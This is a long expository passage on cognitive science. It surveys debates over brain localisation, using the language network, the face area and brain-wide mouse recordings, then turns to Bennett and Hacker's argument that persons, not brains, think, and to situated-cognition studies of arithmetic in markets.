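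Many other patients lose both language and reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues give these cases little weight, because the language areas lie next to areas with other functions and a stroke often damages both. A patient who keeps one ability and loses the other is more informative. A double dissociation also requires the opposite pattern, and Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2018) found evidence of it in a study of 80 people with brain damage. Damage to the multiple demand network, a set of areas active in many kinds of difficult task, predicted lower scores on reasoning tests but not on a word-production test. Damage to the language areas predicted the reverse.

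This is strong evidence that an adult can reason without the language network, but much weaker evidence that people could have learned to reason without language, since the patients had used language for decades before losing it.

Frontal and temporal areas of the language network both respond when people produce speech and when they understand it. The textbook picture, which goes back to Broca and Wernicke, instead assigns production to frontal areas and understanding to temporal areas. Researchers using individual maps have also found that every area in the network responds to both grammar and the meanings of words, with no separate area for either. Much the same sentences produce the strongest response in each area. The evidence supports localising language as a whole better than localising its parts.

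### The face area

In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found a patch on the underside of the brain, in the fusiform gyrus, that responded more to faces than to other objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. This patch, called the fusiform face area, is smaller and easier to locate than the language network.

Stimulation has since shown that activity there affects what people see. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) worked with a patient who already had electrodes in his brain to locate the source of his epilepsy. When they passed a current through two sites that responded to faces, he said that the doctor in front of him had turned into somebody else and that his nose had sagged and moved to one side. The doctor's body and clothes looked the same. When the team only pretended to switch on the current, the patient noticed nothing.

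In a second study, Vinitha Rangarajan and colleagues (2014) recorded from the fusiform gyrus in ten patients, five on the left side and five on the right, and found sites on both sides that responded to faces. Electrically stimulating the right side changed how faces looked, while stimulating the left side mostly produced simpler effects, such as flashes or changes of colour. So two regions may respond to faces equally well even though only one of them distorts faces when stimulated. The left side may still contribute to face perception in some way that brief stimulation does not reveal.

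Neither study shows that the face area recognises faces by itself. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues used activity in visual cortex to decode whether people were looking at faces, even after leaving out the areas that responded most strongly to faces. The brain itself may or may not use that information.

### Is there a list of functions to locate?

Faces and sentences are fairly easy to define. In *The New Phrenology* (2001), William Uttal argued that most of what psychologists try to locate is not. He accepted that seeing, hearing and movement have their own places in the brain, and objected to locating higher mental functions such as attention, planning or memory. His main argument was roughly this:

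1. To look for the region of a mental function, a researcher must already know what the mental functions are.
2. Nobody can observe mental functions directly. Psychologists infer them from behaviour, and many different sets of inner processes could produce the same behaviour.
3. Psychologists have therefore drawn up many different lists and have no agreed way of choosing between them.
4. A region that "does" something on one of these lists may be the region of something that does not exist as a separate process.

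The philosopher Matthew Crawford's essay *The Limits of Neuro-Talk* (2008) makes a version of this argument about the assumption that the mind comes in separable parts. Subtracting one scan from another makes sense only if the two tasks differ by a part that can be added without changing the rest. Researchers assume this when they design the experiment, and the coloured patch then looks like a discovery that the part exists, even though almost any two tasks will produce some patch.

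In a review of Uttal's book, Anthony Landreth and Robert Richardson (2004) replied that behaviour can provide good evidence for a mental process before anyone scans a brain. For instance, people find it hard to remember a list of digits while repeating a word aloud, but much easier while tapping a simple rhythm. This suggests that remembering digits and speaking share a process that tapping does not use. Psychologists can test that idea in many other ways, and it is still meaningful even if they disagree about what "memory" is in general. Uttal had also complained about differences between individual brains, but Landreth and Richardson thought researchers had found reasonable ways to deal with them.

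Part of the disagreement comes from the word "function". *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) points out that neuroscientists use it, often without saying so, both for things a person does, such as speaking or using a tool, and for the component processes that make these possible. Speaking involves choosing words, controlling the breath and moving the tongue, so we shouldn't expect it to have one region. A component such as finding the right word is a better candidate, but people don't ordinarily experience it as a separate act, so psychologists have to infer that it exists.

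Research on visual illusions shows that Uttal's worry is realistic. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, describe how researchers sort illusions into types, such as illusions of size or of contrast. If being fooled by size illusions were a single trait, people who were strongly fooled by one would tend to be strongly fooled by the others, but the correlations are weak. Some researchers had reported that people with a smaller primary visual cortex were more susceptible to size illusions, but a later study could not replicate this. The original researchers may have been looking for the brain basis of a single trait that doesn't exist.

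The language research partly supports both sides. Linguists usually treat grammar and meaning as separate subjects, but the brain areas do not divide that way. Linking sentences into a story is ordinarily considered part of language, yet the language network responds just as strongly to unconnected sentences. The first list of language areas also included one in the angular gyrus, further back in the brain. Researchers dropped it after finding that it also responded to meaningful pictures and was not sensitive to difficult grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore call the word "language" in "language network" a convenient shorthand. Uttal was right that the labels were unreliable, but researchers were able to begin without a finished list, starting with a rough one and changing it when the evidence did not fit.

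### One region, many tasks

Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that even if psychologists agreed on a list of functions, most brain regions would turn out to contribute to many of them. He calls this neural reuse. On his account, evolution and learning rarely build new circuits for a new ability and usually combine existing ones in new ways.

In a 2010 analysis, Anderson sorted 1,469 imaging experiments into eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, emotion, mathematics and reasoning. He divided the cortex into 66 regions and counted how many kinds of task activated each one. A typical region was active in nine of the eleven. Even pieces about a thousandth the size of the cortex were usually active in more than one kind of task.

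These numbers are weaker evidence against localisation than they look. Most of the experiments reported averages over a group of people, which have the same problem as the average of Anna's and Ben's brains. A large region can also contain several specialised areas side by side, as the region around Broca's area does. And some of the activity may not have been needed for the task. For example, healthy people's language areas respond a little when they judge the meanings of pictures, so the areas would look shared in Anderson's count, even though people with severe aphasia do this task normally.

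Some brain regions do serve more than one mental function. The multiple demand network responds to difficult tasks of many kinds, even when researchers map it in each person separately. There is causal evidence for other cases. In 2005 Elena Rusconi and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left angular gyrus, and people got worse both at telling their fingers apart and at judging the size of numbers.

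Anderson thinks a region may perform the same basic operation each time, while the task it serves depends on which other regions it is working with, much as a pump does the same thing in a fountain and a dishwasher. He therefore does not conclude that regions are interchangeable. If he is right, the brain does have localised functions, but they are not the ones named in psychology textbooks. These operations are hard to specify. "Keeping several items in order" might cover fingers, numbers and much else, but a vague enough description will fit any set of results.

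### Recording from the whole mouse brain

Most brain researchers look where they already expect to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of European and US laboratories, instead recorded from nearly everywhere in the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

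A mouse sees a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and has to move it to the middle by turning a wheel with its front paws. If it succeeds, it gets a drop of water. If it turns the wheel the wrong way, it hears a burst of noise and has to wait. The patch is sometimes faint, and on some trials it is invisible, so the mouse has to guess. It can do better than chance because the patch has an 80% chance of being on one side for 20 to 100 trials in a row, after which the likely side switches without warning. The mice learned to use this, and guessed right on 58.7% of the invisible trials.

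Twelve laboratories ran the same task with 139 mice and inserted thin probes 699 times, covering 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 separate signals, many of which mixed activity from several neurons. About 75,700 clearly came from single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 regions. The researchers decoded four variables from the activity in each region. For three of them, they also tested single neurons with the other variables held constant. This control matters because a well-trained mouse usually makes the choice that fits the patch, so a neuron that tracks the choice will also seem to track the patch.

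| What the researchers looked for | Where they found it |
|---|---|
| Side of the patch, in the first 100 ms | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% in any region |
| The mouse's choice, in the 100 ms before it moved | 4% of neurons, with the strongest signals in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
| Reward or noise | Nearly every region |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of 201 regions |

The patch's signal was the most restricted of the four. It appeared after about 34 ms in the part of the thalamus that receives input from the eyes and after about 42 ms in the primary visual cortex, which is close to the textbook account. It reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after about 100 ms. But when the researchers pooled neurons from different mice, they found some trace of the patch in 104 regions.

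The widespread reward signal may have little to do with reward itself, because it rose and fell about ten times a second in many regions at once, in time with the mouse's licking. The choice signal is harder to attribute to something else, because the researchers measured it before the wheel moved and compared trials with the same patch.

The laboratories also looked for what the mouse expected before the patch appeared. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) report in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* that at least 20% to 30% of regions encode this expectation. They calculated what an ideal observer would expect on each trial from all the earlier trials, then tried to predict that number from brain activity just before the patch appeared. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions (30%), without correcting for the number of regions tested. Chance alone would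 produce about 12. When they added a second kind of recording from the surface of the cortex and applied a strict correction, 58 regions (24%) remained. These included the primary visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that supplies it, where few people would have looked for an expectation.

A mouse that expects the patch on the left might lean or look to the left, and the neurons might be following its posture. The researchers checked this with video and could predict the expectation from the mouse's body in 65 of 171 sessions, so posture carried some of the information. But after they subtracted what the video could predict, they could still decode the rest from the neurons. The decoded expectation also predicted which way the mice turned the wheel when the patch was invisible. The mice seem to have based their expectation on an average of their last five or six choices, so it was not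 quite ideal.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out the idea that only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. Recordings can't establish this because, as with other decoding, a region may carry information about a choice without helping to make it. Once a choice has formed somewhere, the brain may send copies of it elsewhere, perhaps to prepare the body or to tell the mouse's own movements apart from events in the world. They also note that in earlier experiments, animals sometimes behaved almost as before when researchers silenced regions with clear decision signals. Finding out which of the signals the mice need would require silencing many regions in turn during this same task.

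The recordings are evidence against the simpler view that information about a choice or an expectation exists only in a few specialised places. How far this applies to people is uncertain. All mammals share the basic layout of the brain, so it would be surprising if human expectations affected activity only in the frontal lobes. But these mice had spent weeks learning a single task for a water reward, and much of the widespread activity came from movement, whereas a person silently working out a tax return hardly moves. Mice also have no language, so we can't learn from them whether language has its own network.

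### Are anatomical areas the right units?

A function could have a place in the brain that is not one of the areas on an anatomical map. In *The Dangers of Cortical Brain Maps*, Hayden wrote that the numbered maps had been helpful but were now needlessly constraining. In 2026, Hayden, Heilbronner and Yoo extended this into a general argument against treating brain areas as the basic units of the cortex.

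They argue that if areas were natural units, different ways of finding their borders should agree, but maps based on the appearance of cells seldom match maps based on connections. They also argue that other kinds of organisation in the cortex are just as important, including layers, columns, small patches, networks that span several lobes, and gradients, in which a property changes gradually from one end of the cortex to the other. Finally, they think the evidence matching areas to mental functions is weaker than most neuroscientists suppose, and that many functions are either widely distributed or follow networks and gradients that cross the borders between areas.

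In *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026) directly tested the borders in the mouse prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The map they used divides this region into 11 subregions. They recorded 24,248 neurons in awake mice, about half of them in the prefrontal cortex, and described each neuron by how fast and how irregularly it fired, and whether long gaps between its spikes tended to follow other long gaps. They then split the subregions into 42 smaller pieces and grouped pieces with similar neurons, regardless of subregion.

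One group matched a subregion called the infralimbic area. The others crossed borders or turned up in several places. The neurons that responded to a tone did not follow the borders either. The team also analysed 16,148 prefrontal neurons from the International Brain Laboratory's task and found 1,109 whose activity tracked the mouse's choice. These neurons were concentrated in one continuous, unnamed territory that covered parts of at least five subregions. They were more common in places that rank high in the hierarchy of connections within the prefrontal cortex, with a correlation of 0.48.

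This is a problem for the anatomical map but not necessarily for localisation. A continuous territory with many choice neurons is still fairly localised, even if its borders are new. Fedorenko and colleagues firmly favour localisation, and they too reject anatomical borders. They complain that researchers have defined "Broca's area" in so many ways that the name causes confusion, and they define an area by what it responds to in each person. Evidence that an area's responses change from one situation to another would trouble them more. Constable thinks responses do change in this way, and recommends avoiding fixed atlases where possible because the same anatomy can support different functional arrangements.

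### Four positions

Researchers who disagree about localisation mostly hold one of four views:

- **One region per function.** Each mental function has its own region, which does little else.
- **Networks.** A function belongs to a set of connected areas. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) describes this as the working assumption of brain mapping today, on which areas are specialised but also have to work together.
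- **Context-dependent roles.** What a region contributes depends on the task and on what the rest of the brain is doing.
- **Anti-localisationism.** For most mental functions, looking for a place is the wrong way to begin.

The first view fails for language, even though language is one of the best cases for localisation. A network explains the language results better, since several distant areas respond alike and their activity rises and falls together, even when people are listening to a story. The face area comes closer to fitting the first view.

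Choosing between networks and context-dependent roles is harder. To support context-dependent roles, researchers would have to show that the same patch of tissue in the same person does different work in different tasks. The language network is evidence against this for one ability, since it responds in much the same way whether people read passively, memorise sentences or answer questions about them. The multiple demand network is a better candidate, but it might do the same very general thing in every task. The mouse recordings provide little evidence either way because all the mice did the same task.

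*The tip of the iceberg* (Noble, Curtiss and colleagues, 2024) defends the fourth view. It combines neural reuse and context-dependence with degeneracy, the idea that different brain structures can do the same job. Language research provides a clear example. If a child has a stroke in the left half of the brain early enough, a language network can develop in the right half, and the child may grow up with no noticeable difficulty. Adults also often recover quickly from small injuries to the network. So no piece of tissue is essential to language in everyone, though a particular adult may depend heavily on the tissue they have.

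Noble and her colleagues also argue that the usual voxel-by-voxel tests make brain responses look more localised than they are. The tests apply a threshold, which keeps only the strongest part of a response that may extend over much of the brain. This is a fair criticism of many activation maps. But thresholding does not explain the language network's selectivity, because researchers measure the size of the network's response to music or arithmetic directly and find that it is small.

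Ozkirli and colleagues go further and suggest that in some cases nobody may ever be able to match brain activity to behaviour. They imagine an animal with 60 neurons, each on or off, that lifts one leg when it sees red and the other when it sees green. If the code depends on all 60 neurons together, there are 2⁶⁰ possible patterns, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

A code with three neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose an odd number of active neurons means red and an even number means green. The red patterns are 100, 010, 001 and 111, and the green ones are 000, 110, 101 and 011. Each neuron is on in half of the red patterns and half of the green ones, and any two neurons show the same combinations for both colours, so a researcher who recorded only two would learn nothing about the colour. Anyone who recorded all three and thought of counting the active ones could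 easily spot this code, but other codes are much harder to spot.

Not everything in real brains seems to be hidden this way. The International Brain Laboratory used very simple decoders, which add up the weighted activity of neurons, and could decode choice, reward and movement in a large share of the regions studied. More complicated codes may also exist, and simple decoders would miss them.

The anti-localisationism that Noble and her colleagues defend is a matter of degree. They reject the idea that all parts of the brain are interchangeable, and they expect old and automatic functions, such as the early stages of vision, to be more localised than newer ones, which have to reuse existing circuits. Reading is one of these newer functions, since writing is only a few thousand years old. Language fits this prediction only partly. It evolved very recently, and its areas are scattered over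 two lobes, as Anderson's theory predicts, but in adults those areas do not appear to serve any other function.

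## Is it the brain that thinks, or the person?

Researchers who disagree about where memory is in the brain often agree that some part of it does the remembering. They write that the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, remembers a route, or that the visual cortex decides what the eyes are looking at. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003, second edition 2022) that such sentences have no clear meaning. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the claims they object to include Francis Crick's that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore's that it knows them, and Antonio Damasio's that it makes decisions.

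Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They think neuroscientists commit it when they ascribe to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal. They consider "the hippocampus remembers" senseless rather than false, since researchers could have found out by experiment if it were false. In the book's foreword, the physiologist Denis Noble suggests testing a new use of words by stating the opposite and asking whether any experiment could decide between the two. Finding that people with damage to the hippocampus forget routes, for example, would not settle whether the hippocampus remembers or only makes remembering possible, because we would expect that either way.

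### The argument

In *Philosophical Investigations*, which appeared in 1953, two years after his death, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, can we say that it sees, hears or is conscious. Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, reconstructs the argument that Bennett and Hacker build on this remark:

1. A psychological word can meaningfully apply to something only if that thing could meet the criteria for the word.
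2. The criteria for psychological words are human behaviour, or behaviour that resembles it.
3. So a psychological word can meaningfully apply only to something that can behave somewhat as people do.
4. Neither the brain nor any part of it can behave like this.
5. So psychological words do not meaningfully apply to the brain or its parts.

The argument depends mainly on premise 1. A criterion here is a kind of evidence that belongs to the meaning of a word. Suppose somebody asks Ruth who taught her French, and she answers correctly that it was Mrs Keller. Her answer is evidence that she remembers, and a child who didn't know that such answers count as evidence would not yet understand the word "remember". Activity in Ruth's hippocampus may also be evidence that she remembers, but researchers had to discover that connection, and to do so they first had to tell from people's behaviour who remembered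 and who did not.

Criteria can mislead, since Ruth might remember the name and keep quiet, or not remember it and say it as a lucky guess. Glock therefore claims only that "remember" would mean something different if no behaviour at all counted as showing it, not that remembering consists of behaviour.

Glock accepts the argument but thinks "mereological fallacy" is a bad name for the mistake. A fallacy is normally a piece of faulty reasoning, whereas "the hippocampus remembers" is a single sentence. Nor is the problem really about parts and wholes, since Ruth's hand can hurt although it is only a part of her, and Bennett and Hacker also apply Wittgenstein's remark to plants and computers, which are not parts of a person. Glock prefers to call it a category mistake, which means applying a word to something that is not even a candidate for it, such as asking how much Tuesday weighs.

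### The mind as a set of capacities

If the brain does not think, it may seem that some other thing must. Glock replies that the mind is not a thing of any kind. To have a mind is to have a range of capacities, such as being able to perceive, reason, want and feel. He distinguishes a capacity from several things that people confuse it with:

| | When Ruth remembers her teacher's name |
|---|---|
| Capacity | Ruth can say who taught her French. She can do this even while she is busy with something else. |
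| Exercise | She tells a friend the name, or silently recalls it. |
| Conditions | Something gives her an occasion to recall it, and she does not have a high fever. |
| Possessor | Ruth |
| Vehicle | The physical structure that makes the capacity possible, here in her brain |

On this account, the identity theory confuses a capacity with its vehicle. Behaviourists, who tried to define mental words by what people do, confused a capacity with its exercise.

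Brain imaging is still useful. Researchers could compare scans of Ruth recalling names with scans of her reading names aloud. If an area is more active during recall, and damage to it makes people worse at recalling names, it is probably part of the vehicle of this ability. If Ruth cannot recall a name but picks it out at once from a list, she has kept some of what she learned, and researchers could use scans to find out whether recall and recognition depend on different processes.

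A scan cannot establish by itself that someone remembered anything. Even a perfectly accurate classifier of remembering has to learn from trials that researchers have sorted by what people said or did. In *Explaining How the Mind Works*, Trigg and Kalish (2011) distinguish the question of what thinking is from the question of what is causally necessary for a creature to think, and they hold that brain science answers only the second. Anyone who can use the word "remember" already has a working answer to what remembering is, and without that answer nobody could say what memory research was about.

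Bennett and Hacker also object to saying that the brain stores memories in the strength of the connections between its neurons. They list Bennett himself among the scientists who have made this mistake. In Glock's terms, Ruth has kept an ability, and the connections are part of its vehicle. An experiment that weakened the connections and made her forget the name would be equally informative under either description.

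Glock thinks they go too far when they deny that the brain is the organ of thought. They argue that people also need a brain to walk, and that this doesn't make it the organ of walking. Glock answers that the brain moves the legs only through nerves and muscles, but is directly responsible for a person's ability to think. He accepts that people think with their brains, as they run with their legs, but it doesn't follow that the brain thinks or that the legs run. Glock's argument is stronger. If the brain is the vehicle of thinking, then a neuroscientist who studies it is studying how people are able to think, not merely something that happens while they think.

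### Searle and Dennett

John Searle objects that Bennett and Hacker confuse how we recognise a mental state with the state itself. People can tell that Ruth is in pain because she winces, but the pain is what she feels. Similarly, something might think even if nobody could tell from its behaviour. Glock replies that the question "Does the brain think?" must have a meaning before it can have a true answer, and that the criteria for telling whether something thinks help to give it one.

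This reply depends on a theory of meaning that many philosophers reject. For centuries people recognised gold by its colour and weight, but according to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the word referred to the metal itself, whatever that turned out to be. Chemists later discovered that it is the element with 79 protons. If "remember" works like "gold", it refers to whatever process goes on in people who remember, and researchers might one day find the same process in something that does not behave like a person. Glock acknowledges that Kripke and Putnam's view of meaning has been dominant and does not try to refute it in his article, so Premise 1 is much more controversial than it looks. Searle's objection gives no reason to believe that the hippocampus remembers, but it makes the question harder to settle by looking at how people use words.

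Daniel Dennett accepts the argument as far as step 3 and rejects premise 4. He thinks parts of the brain behave enough like people to have reduced versions of mental states, though not full human beliefs. A small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor without really knowing what a doctor is, and a part of the brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Hornsby (2000) recalls in *Personal and sub-personal* that Dennett himself had distinguished explanations about people from explanations about brains in 1969.

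The reduced beliefs he describes are supposed to help explain full ones. To explain how Ruth recognises Mrs Keller, a scientist might divide the task among parts that sort of recognise eyes, mouths and hair, then divide each of those tasks among simpler parts. This would explain nothing if the parts at every level were as clever as Ruth, but they become less clever at each step, until the scientist reaches parts that need no psychological description.

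Glock points out that the child fully believes some simpler things, such as that there is a toy car in the room, while no part of the brain fully believes anything. He also asks what "sort of recognises" means. If Dennett explains it with more psychological words, the same question applies to them. If it means only that a process in this part of the brain helps Ruth to recognise faces, the sentence makes sense, but "recognises" is then just shorthand for that process's role.

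Dennett could accept the second answer and give up little. He explains a difficult task by dividing it into easier ones, and the explanation still works if scientists describe the easier tasks without psychological words. Glock's argument does not settle whether such words help scientists find a good division, which is a question about research methods.

### Do neurons literally expect things?

In her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor defends scientists who apply psychological words to neurons. Smortchkova's review of the book mentions a journal article about neurons in the parietal cortex that represent confidence in a decision. Figdor thinks such words can be literally true of neurons, in the same sense as they are of people. In a blog post, *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she argues that even if we first learned about minds from human beings, human beings don't necessarily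 set the standard for using the words correctly.

Part of her evidence comes from mathematical models that fit both people and neurons. One kind of model describes learning from errors, in its simplest form by the rule

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (reward − old expectation).

If an animal expects 2 drops of juice and gets 5, the error is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, its expectation rises by a tenth of the error, from 2 to 2.3. Researchers have used more elaborate versions of this rule to describe both how people learn and how certain neurons fire. Glock replies that the same mathematics can fit very different things. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move, but the planets are not trying to obey them. A neuron also doesn't do the other things that go with expecting something, such as reconsidering when someone objects.

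Another of Figdor's examples makes her view harder to accept. Some theorists who think the brain works by prediction use the technical word "surprisal" for the mismatch between a predicted signal and the actual one. Figdor says they should simply write "surprise". But surprisal and surprise are different things, even in people. In information theory, the surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p. Any particular sequence of eight tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1/256, and so a surprisal of 8. Eight heads in a row would surprise most people, but a jumbled sequence with the same surprisal would not.

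Figdor thinks her strongest rivals are those who say that scientists use the words in a technical sense. She challenges them to explain, without assuming their conclusion, why the technical word does not refer to the same thing as the ordinary one. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on her book, argues that most such uses merely extend senses the words already had, which may concern only behaviour.

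Bennett and Hacker accept technical terms, but they object when a scientist introduces a word in a technical sense and then draws a conclusion that relies on its ordinary sense. Suppose that some cells in a rat's hippocampus keep firing for a minute after the rat leaves a corner of its cage, and a researcher says that the cells "remember" the corner. This is harmless if "remember" just means that the firing continues. But the researcher would be mistaken to conclude that the rat remembers the corner, because the rat may be unable to use the activity to find its way back.

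### What this means for imaging

If Bennett and Hacker are right, neuroscientists should write that activity in the hippocampus helps Ruth to remember the name, not that the hippocampus remembers it. Most of their findings would still hold after this correction. In Henson's memory experiment, for example, the volunteers remembered the words or just knew them, and the dispute over whether they used one kind of memory or two doesn't depend on saying that any brain region remembers.

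The correction matters more when the misuse of a word takes the place of an explanation. "Ruth remembered the name because her hippocampus remembered it" leaves remembering unexplained. But a researcher who found out what the hippocampus does when Ruth recalls a name, and how it works with other areas, would have the beginnings of a mechanistic explanation of her ability. The argument doesn't rule this out, and Bennett and Hacker say that neuroscience should explain the neural conditions that make perception, thought and memory possible. In their reply to Dennett and Searle (2006), they say they wanted to clarify scientists' concepts, not to offer rival theories.

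The critics also make some stronger claims. They think conceptual confusion has made some research futile, including work on mental imagery and voluntary movement. It may have, but they have to show this experiment by experiment. They also deny that brain science can replace ordinary explanations of what people do in terms of their reasons. If Ruth calls her old teacher, Mrs Keller, "Margaret" because Mrs Keller once asked her to, a scan may show how Ruth was able to remember the request, but the request is still her reason.

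A more radical claim is that the identity theory makes no sense. As *Bennett and Hacker on neural materialism* (2008) points out, this would mean that many philosophers and neuroscientists hold a view that is meaningless rather than false. The argument about psychological words does not obviously establish this claim. When Ruth waves, it is Ruth who waves, not her arm, but her wave may consist entirely of arm movements. An identity theorist could similarly say that Ruth remembers, and that her remembering is a process in her brain.

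### How this compares with situated cognition

Glock wants to combine this view with situated cognition. In both, the unit of analysis is the whole living creature in its surroundings. Asked where Ruth remembered the name, Bennett and Hacker would answer "on the bus", not "in her hippocampus". Glock also thinks supporters of situated cognition need the argument that brains don't think. If parts of the brain did the real thinking, a person's surroundings would matter only through their effects on those parts.

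Bennett and Hacker ask what it makes sense to say, whereas many researchers on situated cognition distrust definitions that philosophers work out in advance and prefer to run experiments. The conclusion that the person thinks is also weaker than the thesis of extended cognition, that tools can be parts of thinking. Suppose Ruth finds her teacher's name in an old school notebook. Bennett and Hacker would say that Ruth now knows the name and the notebook knows nothing. But on their view her hippocampus knows nothing either, and it is still part of what enables her to remember. We would need a different argument to decide whether the notebook could also be part of what enables her to remember.

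## How do tools, language and surroundings change what people can think?

Ruth found a name in her old notebook that she might never have recalled otherwise. In the 1980s a few anthropologists, psychologists and education researchers began to study this kind of help in kitchens and street markets and on ships, because they thought laboratory psychology was missing it. Situated cognition grew out of their work.

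### Plans, shoppers and classrooms

At the time, most psychologists who studied thinking were cognitivists, who hold that thinking consists of operations on symbols inside the head. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written programs that solved puzzles by representing the situation, searching for steps that would reach the goal, and carrying them out. Psychologists compared such programs with volunteers who solved the same puzzles in a quiet room. Edwin Hutchins recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that anthropologists had also come to focus on what is inside the head. They asked what a person must know to belong to a culture, and neglected how people use their surroundings to find things out.

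In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, attacked the cognitivist view that people act by carrying out plans. She filmed pairs of people using an unfamiliar photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had assumed that users would follow a plan, and the system estimated their progress from the few things it could detect, such as button presses. If users misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something that fitted the plan, the system moved on to the next instruction, and they discovered the mistake only later. Suchman accepted that people make plans, but in her view they use a plan while they act, and it does not settle the details of what they do. A canoeist may study some rapids from the bank and decide to keep to the left of a rock, but once she is in the water she steers by what the current is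 doing.

Jean Lave made a similar case about arithmetic in *Cognition in Practice* (1988). She and her colleagues followed 25 adults around supermarkets in California as they worked out which products were the best value, and later gave them an arithmetic test. The shoppers got 98% of their sums right in the supermarket and 59% on the test. Part of this gap arises because a shopper can drop an awkward sum and buy the packet that fits in the cupboard, whereas a skipped test question counts as a wrong answer.

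In one of Lave's examples, a man on a diet needed three quarters of his usual two thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. He filled a measuring cup to the two-thirds line, tipped the cheese onto a board, patted it into a circle, cut a cross in it and took away one quarter. This left him with the right amount, half a cup, without his having to multiply the fractions (¾ × ⅔ = ½).

*Situated Cognition and the Culture of Learning* (1989), by John Seely Brown, Allan Collins and Paul Duguid, argues that what people learn is partly a product of the activity in which they learn it. Children pick up thousands of words a year by talking and reading, but a teacher has time to teach only a couple of hundred from definitions, and pupils can misuse words learned that way. One pupil who had looked up "stimulate" and found "stir up" wrote that Mrs Morrow stimulated the soup. Brown, Collins and Duguid wanted teaching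 to be more like an apprenticeship, in which pupils learn to use an idea by working alongside someone who already uses it.

### Arithmetic in street markets

In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five children, aged 9 to 15, who sold food on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers bought things from them and asked about prices and change. Later they gave each child a more formal test with similar sums. The children answered 98% of the 63 street questions correctly, compared with 74% of the word problems on the test and 37% of the sums without a story.

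A 12-year-old who sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each shows what went wrong. Asked on the street for the price of four, the child started from the price of three, 105, added 30 and then 5, and got 140. On the test, the same child wrote that 35 × 4 was 200. Four fives are 20, so the child wrote 0 and carried 2, but then added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of afterwards. A seller who charged 200 for four coconuts would probably have noticed the mistake.

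Five children are too few to support a strong conclusion. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern would hold in a large sample, and whether children who had learned arithmetic only at school would have the opposite trouble. They studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 schoolchildren who had no experience of selling.

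In Kolkata, researchers posed as customers and asked 201 child vendors for unusual quantities. A child might have to price 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo (16 rupees) and 1.4 kg of onions at 15 rupees a kilo (21 rupees), add them to get 37, and give 163 rupees change from a 200-rupee note. Between 95% and 98% of the children got each transaction right by their second try, mostly in their heads. The researchers then said who they were and gave the same children school problems. Only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another on paper, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. When the researchers asked similar division questions aloud, 3% could answer them, so reading and writing weren't the only difficulty.

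The two studies in Delhi compared working children with schoolchildren:

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| **First Delhi study** | | |
| Three sales, real for the workers and pretend for the pupils | 96–99% correct | 51–69% correct |
| Questions about imaginary sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| **Second Delhi study** | | |
| Sales, with a time limit and no paper for the pupils | 85% | 10% |
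| Story about a boy shopping for vegetables, no paper | 36% | 1% |
| Subtraction and division questions asked aloud, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |

The schoolchildren could do single steps but had great difficulty combining several. Their written methods were very slow. In the first Delhi study, they wrote an average of 102 numbers each, and about one in six relied heavily on tally marks and similar counting. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding. Many of the working children instead broke a hard problem into easy ones. To multiply 43 by 11, for example, they took ten 43s and added one more 43.

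The working children's methods changed with the question. When it involved the goods they sold at the usual price, 96% got it right and only 4% used pen and paper. When it involved two goods in unfamiliar units, 61% got it right and 41% used pen and paper. For sums that didn't involve goods, 58% used pen and paper. Banerjee and colleagues think these children do badly at school arithmetic because they fall back on written methods they have never mastered instead of using the mental methods they know.

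The researchers also tested some more ordinary explanations. Asking the market questions first seemed to make working children less anxious, but it did not improve their answers to the school questions. Prizes did not help the schoolchildren, and neither group did better when the researchers hinted at an easier method.

The article's title is still stronger than some of its results. On addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers, working children answered 72% correctly with a concrete story and 64% without one. The difference is real, but the children kept most of their skill without the story. They did worst at long division, which none of the purchases had required. Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (1988), an earlier study of Brazilian sweet sellers, also found some transfer. Sellers who went to school used street methods on school problems and, to a limited extent,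 school methods in selling. The Indian children were also not randomly assigned to markets or classrooms, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The data are very good evidence that a child's performance in one setting is a poor guide to their performance in another, but weaker evidence that the knowledge itself is tied to the market.

### Turning pieces in Tetris

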